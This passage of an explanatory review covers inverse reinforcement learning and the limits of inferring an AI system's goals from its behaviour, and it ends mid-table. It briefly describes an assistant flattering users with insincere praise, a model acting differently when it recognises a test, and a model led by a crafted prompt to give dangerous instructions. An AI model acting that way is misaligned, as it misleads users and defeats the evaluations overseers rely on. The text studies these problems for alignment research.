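More surprisingly, the observer can also become confident when her two hypotheses are equally bad. Suppose the model tosses a fair coin for each task and she again considers only the two preferences. The gap is zero, but each toss multiplies or divides the odds by 7.4, and 100 tosses are unlikely to balance exactly. About three times in four, she will end with odds of nearly 3,000 to 1 or more in favour of one task. Another 100 tosses could easily make her as confident of the other.

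### How much error can the observer's model contain?

No observer has a perfect model of how an agent plans, so it matters how wrong her model can be before she infers the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked this out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for the planners that researchers most often assume. Their observer sees the agent's entire policy, so none of her errors come from having too little data.

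Let f be the planner she assumes and g the agent's real planner. If the agent's reward function is R*, she sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). Her model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Whatever she infers is then as good as the truth.
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce, so she never sees behaviour that her model calls impossible.
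3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. This means that she would get the right answer if her model were correct.
4. f and g are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

Two reward functions are equivalent in the strict sense if they rank all possible policies in the same order, and in the lenient sense if they agree on which policies are best.

If the observer assumes the agent is perfectly optimal, her model tolerates no misspecification on either meaning. She takes the actions the agent uses in a situation to be exactly the best ones, so if the real planner ever selects any other set, she infers a reward function whose best policies differ from those of the true one. On the strict meaning, she can fail even when the agent is optimal, because optimal behaviour does not show how the agent ranks the options it rejects.

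The Boltzmann model does better because, on the strict meaning, it tolerates any error in β, the agent's reliability, but no other error. If the observer assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2, she infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This is the formal counterpart of the model that really preferred coding. But the strict guarantee requires β to be the same in every situation, so it doesn't cover a language model that chooses carefully after a short prompt and carelessly after a long one.

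Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in a longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that many other planners should behave like this. Suppose a planner responds smoothly to rewards but ignores their overall scale. Shrinking any reward function almost to zero would then leave the policy unchanged, so every reward function would have to give the same policy as no reward at all. A useful smooth planner must therefore respond to scale, and the observer can tolerate an error about scale.

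### Which habits and personas the model tolerates

Under the lenient meaning, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the correct optimal policies if and only if the real planner gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely in every situation. The model therefore tolerates a habit only if a planner with that habit still meets both conditions.

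Suppose a model prefers coding and would pick it 88% of the time without a habit of taking the first-listed task, but the habit overrides this preference in some fraction of cases. When coding is listed second, it remains the more likely choice as long as the habit takes over in less than about 43% of cases. If the model's preference would lead it to pick coding only 60% of the time, the limit falls to about 17%. The half-habitual flight-booking model is exactly at its limit, because it took the cheaper offer only half the time when that offer came second.

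Even a habit within these limits distorts the strength of the inferred preference. If it takes over in a fifth of cases, the model that prefers coding picks coding 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. An observer who assumes that β is 1 will calculate that coding is worth 2.2 more than writing in the first case and 0.9 more in the second, when the true difference is 2. She will correctly infer that the model prefers coding, but she could easily misjudge how much it would give up for it.

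The observer is most likely to get weak preferences wrong. If a model would pick coding 51% of the time, a habit of picking the first option that takes over in 3% of cases is enough to make writing the likelier choice whenever it comes first. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a more general result. They measure the distance between reward functions rather than treating them as either equivalent or not. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. For any planner that responds continuously to rewards, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can produce an error close to 1. The simplest cases are agents that are nearly indifferent, because a tiny reward function and its negative produce almost the same policy. Excluding small reward functions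 does not solve the problem, because an agent can also be nearly indifferent if its reward function gives almost the same large reward to everything.

Personas fail the test when the observer looks for a single attitude to price across all prompts. The thrifty accountant and the hotel concierge make opposite choices, so any fixed attitude to price contradicts the model's likeliest action in at least one role. If the observer does not record the prompts, her answer depends on how often users asked for each persona. With 60 accountant sessions and 40 concierge sessions, she will infer that the model likes to save money, and with the numbers reversed, that it likes luxury. She could infer a goal for each persona and average them, but that step is not part of the Boltzmann model.

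### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

Planning ahead requires a *discount factor*, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait, and some view of the environment's *dynamics*, meaning what each action leads to. The observer has to assume both. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if either assumption is even slightly wrong, a wide class of models cannot guarantee a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Their 2024 analysis shows that the inferred reward function may also be far from the true one even when the error is small, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

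The proof relies on pairs of reward functions that produce the same behaviour under one discount factor and different behaviour under another. Suppose a coding agent can submit a patch at once, which is worth 8 to it, or write tests first and submit afterwards. Under reward function A, writing the tests is worth 0 and the tested submission is worth 10. Under reward function B, writing the tests is worth −90 and the tested submission is worth 110. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, so the value of testing first is

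- under A: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- under B: −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9

Testing first beats submitting at once by the same margin in both cases, so the agent behaves identically. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.89 gets 8.9 for A and 7.9 for B. She therefore expects an agent with reward function B to usually submit at once. So when she sees the agent write tests, she rules out B, even if B is its true reward function. A smaller error in the discount factor would lead to the same mistake if the numbers in B were larger.

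Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist in every environment where actions affect what happens next. The two reward functions in a pair can be almost 1 apart by the observer's measure, so whichever single function she infers must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a function picked at random would be about as far off.

Errors about the dynamics cause the same problem. In one of their examples, every move on a grid may slip, so a step to the right is equally likely to land on the square to the right, the one above it or the one below it. One reward function could pay 1 for each of these landings, and another could pay −1 for the straight one and 2 for each diagonal one. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. Under either function, a step to the right earns 1 on average, so the two produce the same behaviour. An observer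 who thinks the grid is not slippery will take the first to reward moving right and the second to reward moving left.

An observer's errors about the dynamics can include errors about what the agent believes. For example, a language model that deletes a file may believe the file is part of a simulation, while the observer assumes the model believes it is real. Some personas raise the same problem, since a character can have false beliefs as well as unusual preferences.

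B is arguably an implausible reward function, since nobody wants −90 for writing tests and 110 for submitting them, and a prior that favours simple reward functions would give it very little weight. The theorems describe the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but don't predict the typical error. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the counterexamples. For instance, if the agent gets a reward for only one transition, a wrong discount factor doesn't matter, because it doesn't change which policies are best. The restriction helps only if the agent's real reward function satisfies it, as a goal such as reaching the kitchen may well do. But developers train language models on many kinds of task and feedback, so it would be optimistic to assume that any resulting goals are that simple.

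### Do small errors in the model stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer picks the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. They ask whether the observer's error about the reward shrinks as the observer's model of the person improves, and they measure the model's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

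Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any model the observer might use, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose reward function the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They do this by taking the observer's model and raising the probability of exactly the recorded actions under a very different reward function. Such a person might steer at 12.31 degrees but hardly ever at 12.30. Hong and colleagues consider this contrived, and they are probably right that no real person behaves like that.

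Their positive result puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit. The constant c reflects how sharply behaviour depends on the reward, and it must be greater than zero for both the real person and the model. Roughly, this rules out cases where raising a reward makes an action less likely and raising it further makes the action more likely again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them choose vanilla. The condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem, but Hong and colleagues report that many natural biases satisfy it. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, either with simulated biases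 or with one they derived from real people's play.

This appears to contradict the theorems about the discount factor, especially because Hong and colleagues apply their limit to short-sighted planning and to false beliefs about dynamics. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the person's behaviour best, which excludes pairs like A and B. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between rewards, since two reward functions with tiny values can be very close on that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

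For a habit, the condition on c matters more than either objection. The model that always favours the first-listed task behaves the same way whatever its rewards are, so c is zero and the limit does not apply. While coding was listed first, the model's divergence from "prefers coding" was only 0.03 nats per choice, yet the inferred preference was entirely wrong. Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring about agents that pursue their goals in a slightly odd way, but it does not cover behaviour that does not depend on a goal.

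### Why a known bias can help

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares what an observer learns from rational and irrational agents. The paper uses simulated agents because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the observer's answer. To make the irrational agents, it changes the standard equation for optimal planning one part at a time. Some agents plan only a few steps ahead, some overestimate the chance of good outcomes or their control over random events, and some weigh losses more heavily than gains.

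The agents acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Each agent had one of 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the agent's exact bias applied Bayes' rule to sequences of 3, 15 or 30 actions. The researchers scored her by the probability she finally gave to the true reward function.

An irrational agent's goals can be easier to infer than a rational agent's. With 30 actions, every kind of irrationality except the distorted weighing of gains and losses had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with a rational agent. A strong optimistic bias helped the observer most. Results were similar in a more structured grid world, and the effect also appeared in a driving simulation.

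In the driving case, a rational driver merges and stays in her lane whether she likes high or low speeds, so an observer can't tell which she prefers. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed, but not if she likes to go slowly. The bias makes behaviour vary with the goal, and the observer can learn only from such variation. Random error can have the same effect. A perfect planner always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. With β at 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% when it is 3, so the observer can infer the strength of its preference from how often it makes mistakes.

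A list-order bias could be useful in the same way. Suppose the value a model places on coding minus the value it places on writing is equally likely to be 2, 0.5, −0.5 or −2. From a rational model's choices, the observer learns only which task it prefers, which is one bit of information. Another model takes the first-listed task unless the other is better by more than 1. When the observer tries both orders, this model picks its preferred task both times if the difference is 2, and the first-listed task both times if the difference is 0.5. If she knows this rule, she gains 1.5 bits on average, so she learns more from the biased model, although she can no longer tell which task it prefers when the difference is small. The bias has to interact with the model's preferences to be informative. If the model always takes the first-listed task, she learns nothing about its preferences, however accurately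 she describes the habit.

The benefit also disappears if the observer gets the bias wrong. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. This could happen with the 20 choices between coding and writing. If the model in fact slightly preferred writing but its habit hid that preference, an observer who stayed at even odds would give that preference a probability of one half, while one who applied the Boltzmann rule would give it about one in 26 billion.

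The observer may not need to know the bias exactly. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed random noise. Researchers have built models of several well-documented human biases, including short-sightedness and risk aversion. No comparable catalogue exists for language models, and much of the evidence about their biases comes from the same behaviour from which the observer wants to infer their goals.

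## Can an agent's goals and its errors both be learned from behaviour?

An observer who does not know an agent's biases could try to infer both its biases and its goals from its behaviour, by looking for the combination that best explains everything the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this fails without further assumptions, however much behaviour she observes.

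Their proof gives the observer all the behavioural evidence there could be. She knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, so she can already predict every action. All she has to do is split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p such that

p(R) = policy

For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

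### One assistant, five explanations

Suppose an AI assistant meets only two situations. In one, a user shows it a sum with a mistake in it and asks whether the sum is right. In the other, a user shows it a weak poem and asks whether the poem is good. The assistant can criticise or approve, and it always criticises the sum and approves the poem. Each row of the table gives a reward function and a planner that together produce exactly this policy.

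| Explanation | Sum: reward for criticising, approving | Poem: reward for criticising, approving | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Criticises sums and approves poems, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Honest, with a lapse | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Takes the higher reward for sums and the lower for poems |
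| Flattering, with a lapse | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | Takes the lower reward for sums and the higher for poems |

An observer can explain any policy in three ways that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. In the indifferent explanation, the assistant wants nothing and acts purely from habit. In the greedy explanation, it wants to do exactly what it does, so it never makes a mistake. In the anti-greedy explanation, it wants to avoid everything it does, so every action is a mistake.

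A person might seriously propose either of the other two explanations. Perhaps the assistant values honesty but gives in when someone's feelings are at stake, or perhaps it wants to please people but cannot help correcting arithmetic. Reversing both the rewards and the planner turns one explanation into the other, and the predicted behaviour stays the same because the two reversals cancel out. In general, if −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), so whenever (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too.

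All five explanations fit everything the assistant does, but they imply different ways to improve it. If a developer could remove its errors without changing its goal, the honest assistant would start criticising weak poems, the flattering one would start approving wrong sums, and the greedy one would stay the same. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show the risk of acting on an agent's behalf without knowing its goal. Whatever the person does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes their loss at least half the worst possible loss.

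Further tests would not help, because the observer already knows what the assistant would do in them. Reversing the list did help in the example of the model that chose between coding and writing, but only by ruling out one combination of goal and planner, a preference for coding in a model that usually picks its favourite. The model could still prefer coding if its habit of taking the first-listed task always overrode that preference.

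### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not rule out the degenerate explanations, even though they look contrived. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

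Suppose the shortest program for a realistic assistant's policy is a million bits long, and that simple conversions, such as "apply this planner to this reward function", take at most 100 bits each. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour yields the policy after one such conversion. Every such pair must therefore be at least 999,900 bits long, because a shorter one would give a program for the policy of less than a million bits. The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum because an observer can build them by adding a little to the policy's own program. For the indifferent pair, she adds an instruction to ignore the rewards and sets them all to zero. For the greedy pair, she adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and an instruction to take the highest reward. Each of these pairs is at most about 300 bits longer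 than the shortest possible pair.

The reversed pair (−p, −R) has a short description for a simpler reason, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Even a few bits matter under a standard simplicity prior, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so ten bits make a difference of about 1,000 to 1. But which of the two pairs is shorter depends on the programming language, and because both fit all possible behaviour equally well, no observation can correct the initial preference for one over the other.

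The argument also depends on the language in another way, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic conversions be short. This seems fair, though computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Other measures of simplicity do little better:

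- Counting computing time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to check each available action against the policy. But the indifferent planner needs no extra time, and if planners may read the code of a reward function, the greedy pair can run almost as fast.
- Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the indifferent pair, and limiting that of the planner alone favours the greedy one.
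- Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. The observer can get round this by treating the assistant as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a full account of human bias needs a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so an explanation contains information about whoever proposes it. Finally, people have looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

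The point about detail is weak, since the policy already contains the effect of the number on both prices. The point about varying judgements is better, because it concerns information that the policy lacks. Even so, the conjecture could be false for some AI systems. Suppose an assistant stores a goal and searches for ways to achieve it, and that this is also the shortest way to describe its behaviour. The shortest program for the "indifferent" planner would have to run the same search, so it would contain the goal under another name. The true explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and simplicity would favour neither. The proven part of the result shows that simplicity cannot identify the goal. Only the stronger claim, that simplicity favours bad explanations, needs the conjecture.

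### Deciding what counts as an error

The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. She cannot derive these from observation alone. One example is the assumption that an assistant has made a mistake if it misleads a user about the quality of his work. This rules out the explanation that the assistant's goal is to flatter, under which praising the poem is a success.

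The Boltzmann rule is another, since under it the action an agent takes most often in a situation is the one it values most there. If the observer applies the rule to the assistant without restricting the rewards, she gets something like the greedy explanation, in which the assistant simply likes correcting sums and praising poems.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a planner and a reward function together hold information that behaviour lacks, because they determine the policy but can't be determined from it. They compare normative assumptions to the labels in a partly labelled dataset. One example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values take priority over matters of taste when a person's preferences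 conflict. Programmers may add such assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in their data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

Manipulation raises the same question about what to count as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour someone has overridden with a manipulative advertisement or something more extreme. One explanation is that she now wants what the manipulator chose. Another is that she wants what she always did, but her planner no longer pursues it properly. The same two explanations apply to a language model that gives dangerous instructions after a cleverly worded prompt. Recording its behaviour with and without the prompt shows how the prompt changes that behaviour, but not whether it changed the model's goal or made the model fail to achieve the goal it already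 had.

People attribute goals and mistakes to one another all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. This explains well why such attributions work between people, but it gives less support to attributions about AI systems, because assumptions that suit people may lead every observer to the same wrong conclusion about a language model.

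Another reply is that an observer who can predict a system does not need to divide its policy into a goal and errors. This is correct, and it may satisfy philosophers who doubt that there is always a fact about what a system wants. But real observers never know the whole policy. They infer goals partly to predict behaviour in situations they have not seen, and partly to decide which changes would fix a system and which would make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

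### Learning the biases from data

The theorem does not specify how strong the extra assumptions must be. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried using weak ones. They replaced the usual fixed planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, then trained the network to match the behaviour of simulated agents with various biases.

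Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments, so that every map provides evidence about one planner. This assumption alone cannot distinguish an agent that perfectly maximises R from one that perfectly minimises −R, because the two behave identically on every map. They therefore needed a second assumption, and tried two alternatives. Under the first, the observer knows what the agent wants in some tasks and learns its planner from those. Under the second, she knows none of its rewards but assumes that it is close to optimal. She trains a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together until they fit the agent's behaviour.

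The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some agents saw only nearby rewards, some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a version that made random errors. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much real reward a perfect planner would earn by following it, as a percentage of the maximum.

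Averaged over all the agents, the version with some known rewards scored 89.5%, although it used known rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. The version that assumed the agents were near-optimal scored about 86%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed the agents were Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% when it assumed they were perfect, so learning the biases helped.

However, the network planned poorly, which lowered its scores more than learning the biases raised them. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation ignored the biases, but it also beat the learned planners on every biased agent that made no random errors. On two of the agents that made random errors, the exact calculation scored less than 10%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, observers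 will need to combine learning with knowledge of particular biases.

A further test illustrates the theorem. The researchers removed the initial training on a perfect planner, and with it the assumption that the agent was close to optimal. The score fell to roughly zero, yet on new maps with the walls moved, the network predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that kept the assumption. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour well, but the reward function was useless for working out what the agent wanted.

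These were small simulated worlds, and the scoring was lenient. An observer who identifies the best square on a map can get nearly the maximum score by walking there and staying, even if she is wrong about the other squares.

### What an observer can add when the agent is an AI

Researchers may be able to run thousands of copies of an AI system, inspect its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and read its training records, none of which they can do with a person. Because the theorem concerns behaviour alone, this access helps only if it provides information beyond behaviour.

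Copies of an AI system give an observer more behaviour to learn from. She can put the same assistant in the same situation a thousand times, then change one word and start again, and the assistant will not remember the earlier trials. This is extremely useful in practice, but it only brings her closer to knowing the whole policy, and the theorem holds even if she knows all of it. Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* calls this black-box knowledge, however complete it is. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a system that acts differently when it recognises a test violates even the usual conditions for identifying a reward function, because testing changes its behaviour.

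The same action can fit opposite goals when the agent's beliefs are also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

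Now suppose Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Someone who reads the code can tell the money-seeker from the admirer, although both make the same move, but only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. In a neural network the variables have no names, so researchers have to work out what each internal signal represents.

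Even with a perfect account of the mechanism, the observer still has to decide which states count as goals and which processes count as sources of error. Suppose the assistant contains one process that detects faults and another that predicts the user's disappointment. The observer might find from the weights that the second overrides the first for poems, but not whether the assistant is trying to be honest and failing, or balancing honesty against consideration for the user. Examining the weights can still rule out many explanations. For instance, if changing an internal estimate of the user's disappointment changes the assistant's answer, its replies are not a fixed response to the word "poem".

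Records of training come closest to supplying a normative assumption. An observer could assume that a system's goal is whatever its training rewarded, and count departures from that as errors. But a system can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. Developers' instructions also differ from what their training rewards. Suppose developers told an assistant to be honest, but the people who rated its answers preferred praise for their poems. Insincere praise is then an error by the developers' standard but a success by the standard of what training rewarded. Each standard is a normative assumption, and the observer has to defend her choice between them.

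She could also adapt the version of Shah and colleagues' method that uses known rewards. She would train copies of a model to pursue goals she chose, learn from their behaviour how they plan, and use the result to infer the original model's goals. This is promising, but it assumes that each copy learned the goal she trained it to pursue, and that the extra training did not change how it plans.

### Predicting choices in new conditions

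Observers often care less about a complete account of a system's goals than about what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how far past behaviour can answer that. They take the agent's goal and its rationality as given and treat its beliefs as the unknown. In the basic version of their analysis:

- The agent acts on an internal model of what causes what.
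- It always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- It is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment the observer has studied.
- The observer can measure the utility and has data on the effects of every action.

Two internal models can make all the same predictions in a familiar environment but different predictions in a new one. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned from patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Of every 100, 40 have blood pressure at a certain level. A helps 20 of those 40, and B helps all of them. Each treatment also helps 20 of the other 60. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level, and an observer wants to know which treatment the AI will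 now prefer.

For the 40 patients who were already at that level, B still helps 20 more people than A. For the other 60, nobody has seen what either treatment does at the new blood pressure. The AI might believe that A would help all of them and B none, which would put A ahead by 40 patients in 100. It might also believe the reverse, which would put B ahead by 80. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

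In a case like this, she can be sure the AI will choose B only if B's lead among the familiar patients is larger than the number of unfamiliar ones. If 90 patients in 100 already had the right blood pressure and B helped 20 more of those 90 than A did, B would stay ahead by at least 10 whatever the AI believed about the other 10. Bellot and colleagues prove that their general version of this condition is exact, meaning that when it fails, some internal model that fits the data makes the AI choose the other way. Data from several environments can narrow the range. If the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule anything out.

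Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the familiar environment. Any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing that a patient's outcome would have been the same if he had belonged to a different social group. If fairness is judged by that standard, an observer can never show from behaviour that the AI knowingly treats people unfairly, or that it comes close to treating them fairly.

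Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, and that when the measured notion indicates health, the AI's agrees at least 90% of the time. The range of B's possible lead in the example then widens from between −40 and 80 patients in 100 to between −64 and 82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to what she measures, the range covers every possibility. She can also allow for imperfect rationality by requiring one action to beat another by some margin λ before she rules out the worse one.

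The margin λ suits an agent that overlooks small differences, but not one that acts out of habit. An AI that always recommends the first-listed treatment will do so however much better the other one is. To cover such an AI, λ would have to be as large as the greatest loss the habit could cause, and the observer could then rarely rule anything out.

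## How do Bayesian models handle agents that plan badly or act from habit?

An observer who has to supply her own account of an agent's errors can build that account into the planner. Bayes' rule stays the same, but the likelihood now depends on a weakness w as well as a goal g:

P(g, w | actions) ∝ P(actions | g, w) × P(g, w)

An observer finds the probability of a goal by adding up the probabilities of that goal combined with each weakness she has considered. Researchers have tried this with many kinds of weakness, from one bias in an otherwise careful planner to routines that involve no planning.

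### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that have false beliefs and agents that abandon their own plans. It models the second kind with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. Thirty days in advance, the same two offers are worth about 3.2 and 3.4. A person who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes. An ordinary discount factor never causes this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay.

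The agent follows the Boltzmann rule, with this value for an action a in situation s at delay d:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU of the next action at delay d + 1

When planning, the agent has to predict its own next action. A *naive* agent assumes that it will weigh rewards later as it does now, while a *sophisticated* agent knows that rewards will tempt it more as they get closer.

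In the paper's example, Alice walks to lunch in a town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical donut stores. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes one of the donut stores, and goes into that store instead. A good planner would have gone to the other donut store, which was closer, if she wanted donuts, or kept walking if she wanted the cafe.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a naive agent could end up there. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while the cafe's meal is worth nothing on arrival and 10 one step later. From the start, the nearer donut store is 3 steps away, the one on the route is 4 and the cafe is 6. With k at 1, Alice values her options as follows.

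| Where Alice is | Nearer donut store | Donut store on the route | Cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| One step from the store on the route | passed up | 2.33 | 2.00 |

She sets out for the cafe and gives in to donuts on the way. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees that she would give in too if she took the short route. She takes an 8-step detour to the cafe, which she values at 1.00.

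If Alice is naive, her walk implies that the cafe's meal is worth between 7.2 and 11.7 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer donut store, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the donuts. She therefore prefers the cafe overall, though she never ate there. If she knew the town, the main alternative explanation is that she makes very large random errors.

Evans and colleagues gave their observer uniform priors over the agent's rewards, beliefs, discounting, random error and type (naive, sophisticated or neither). They divided the continuous quantities into a grid and computed the posterior by checking every combination. In one test, the agent ate donuts on two days out of three and took the long route to the cafe on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference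 for donuts and had to treat the cafe trip as a random error.

Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. This suggests that people don't simply count choices, since the agent chose donuts on two of the three walks. The margin of error is 7 points, so the result doesn't establish that most people would think this.

People were less likely to choose temptation as an explanation when they knew less about the agent. In one experiment, 120 participants had already seen the agent prefer the cafe and knew that its beliefs were accurate. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, participants knew neither fact, and they more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut store or liked the other one better. The model also favoured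 such explanations, because temptation produces Alice's walk only if her rewards fall within a narrow range. If the cafe's meal could be worth anything from 0 to 45 in the example above, only a tenth of that range would produce her walk.

### Plans that stop too early

Alice's problem is how she weighs rewards, but she can still think through the whole walk. Many agents can't plan that far. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed, assumes an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

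1. The agent draws a random *search budget*, the number of situations it will consider before acting. With the settings in their main experiments, the average is about 38.
2. It searches forward from its current position. The probability of exploring a situation next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is.
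3. When it finds the goal or uses up the budget, it carries out the plan it has, which may lead only part of the way.
4. If the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and searches again.

The observer can't calculate the probability of every possible plan, so she keeps a sample of guesses called *particles*. Each particle combines one goal with one partial plan. When she sees a new action, she extends only the plans that have run out, then reweights the particles by how well they predicted what happened. If a few particles hold most of the weight, she copies those and drops the weakest. She can also revive a goal she had dropped, or replan from the point where a particle's plan went wrong.

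An agent in a maze wants the blue gem, one of three gems behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent uses its only key on the first door in the way, without noticing that it needed to collect two more keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. Suppose the observer has 10 particles for each gem, and the plan in 6 of the blue particles includes opening that door, compared with only 1 particle for each of the other gems. The probability that the agent wants the blue gem then rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

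An observer using the Boltzmann rule reaches the opposite conclusion, because the rule assumes the agent has already solved the maze, and for such an agent, opening the door is a disastrous way to get the blue gem. The observer therefore counts the mistake as evidence against the goal that caused it. The limited planner can make this mistake because it ignores the doors when estimating the remaining distance, so opening the first one looks like progress.

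In a pilot study, eight people judged an agent's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with Bayesian IRL using the Boltzmann rule. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. People changed their minds about its goal, but the Boltzmann model's estimate stayed the same because the rule treats an agent accidentally undoing its own steps as fairly likely.

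The advantage is less clear in how often each method ranked the true goal first. The table shows these rates after a quarter and after three quarters of the actions.

| Task | Limited planner, early | Boltzmann, early | Limited planner, late | Boltzmann, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
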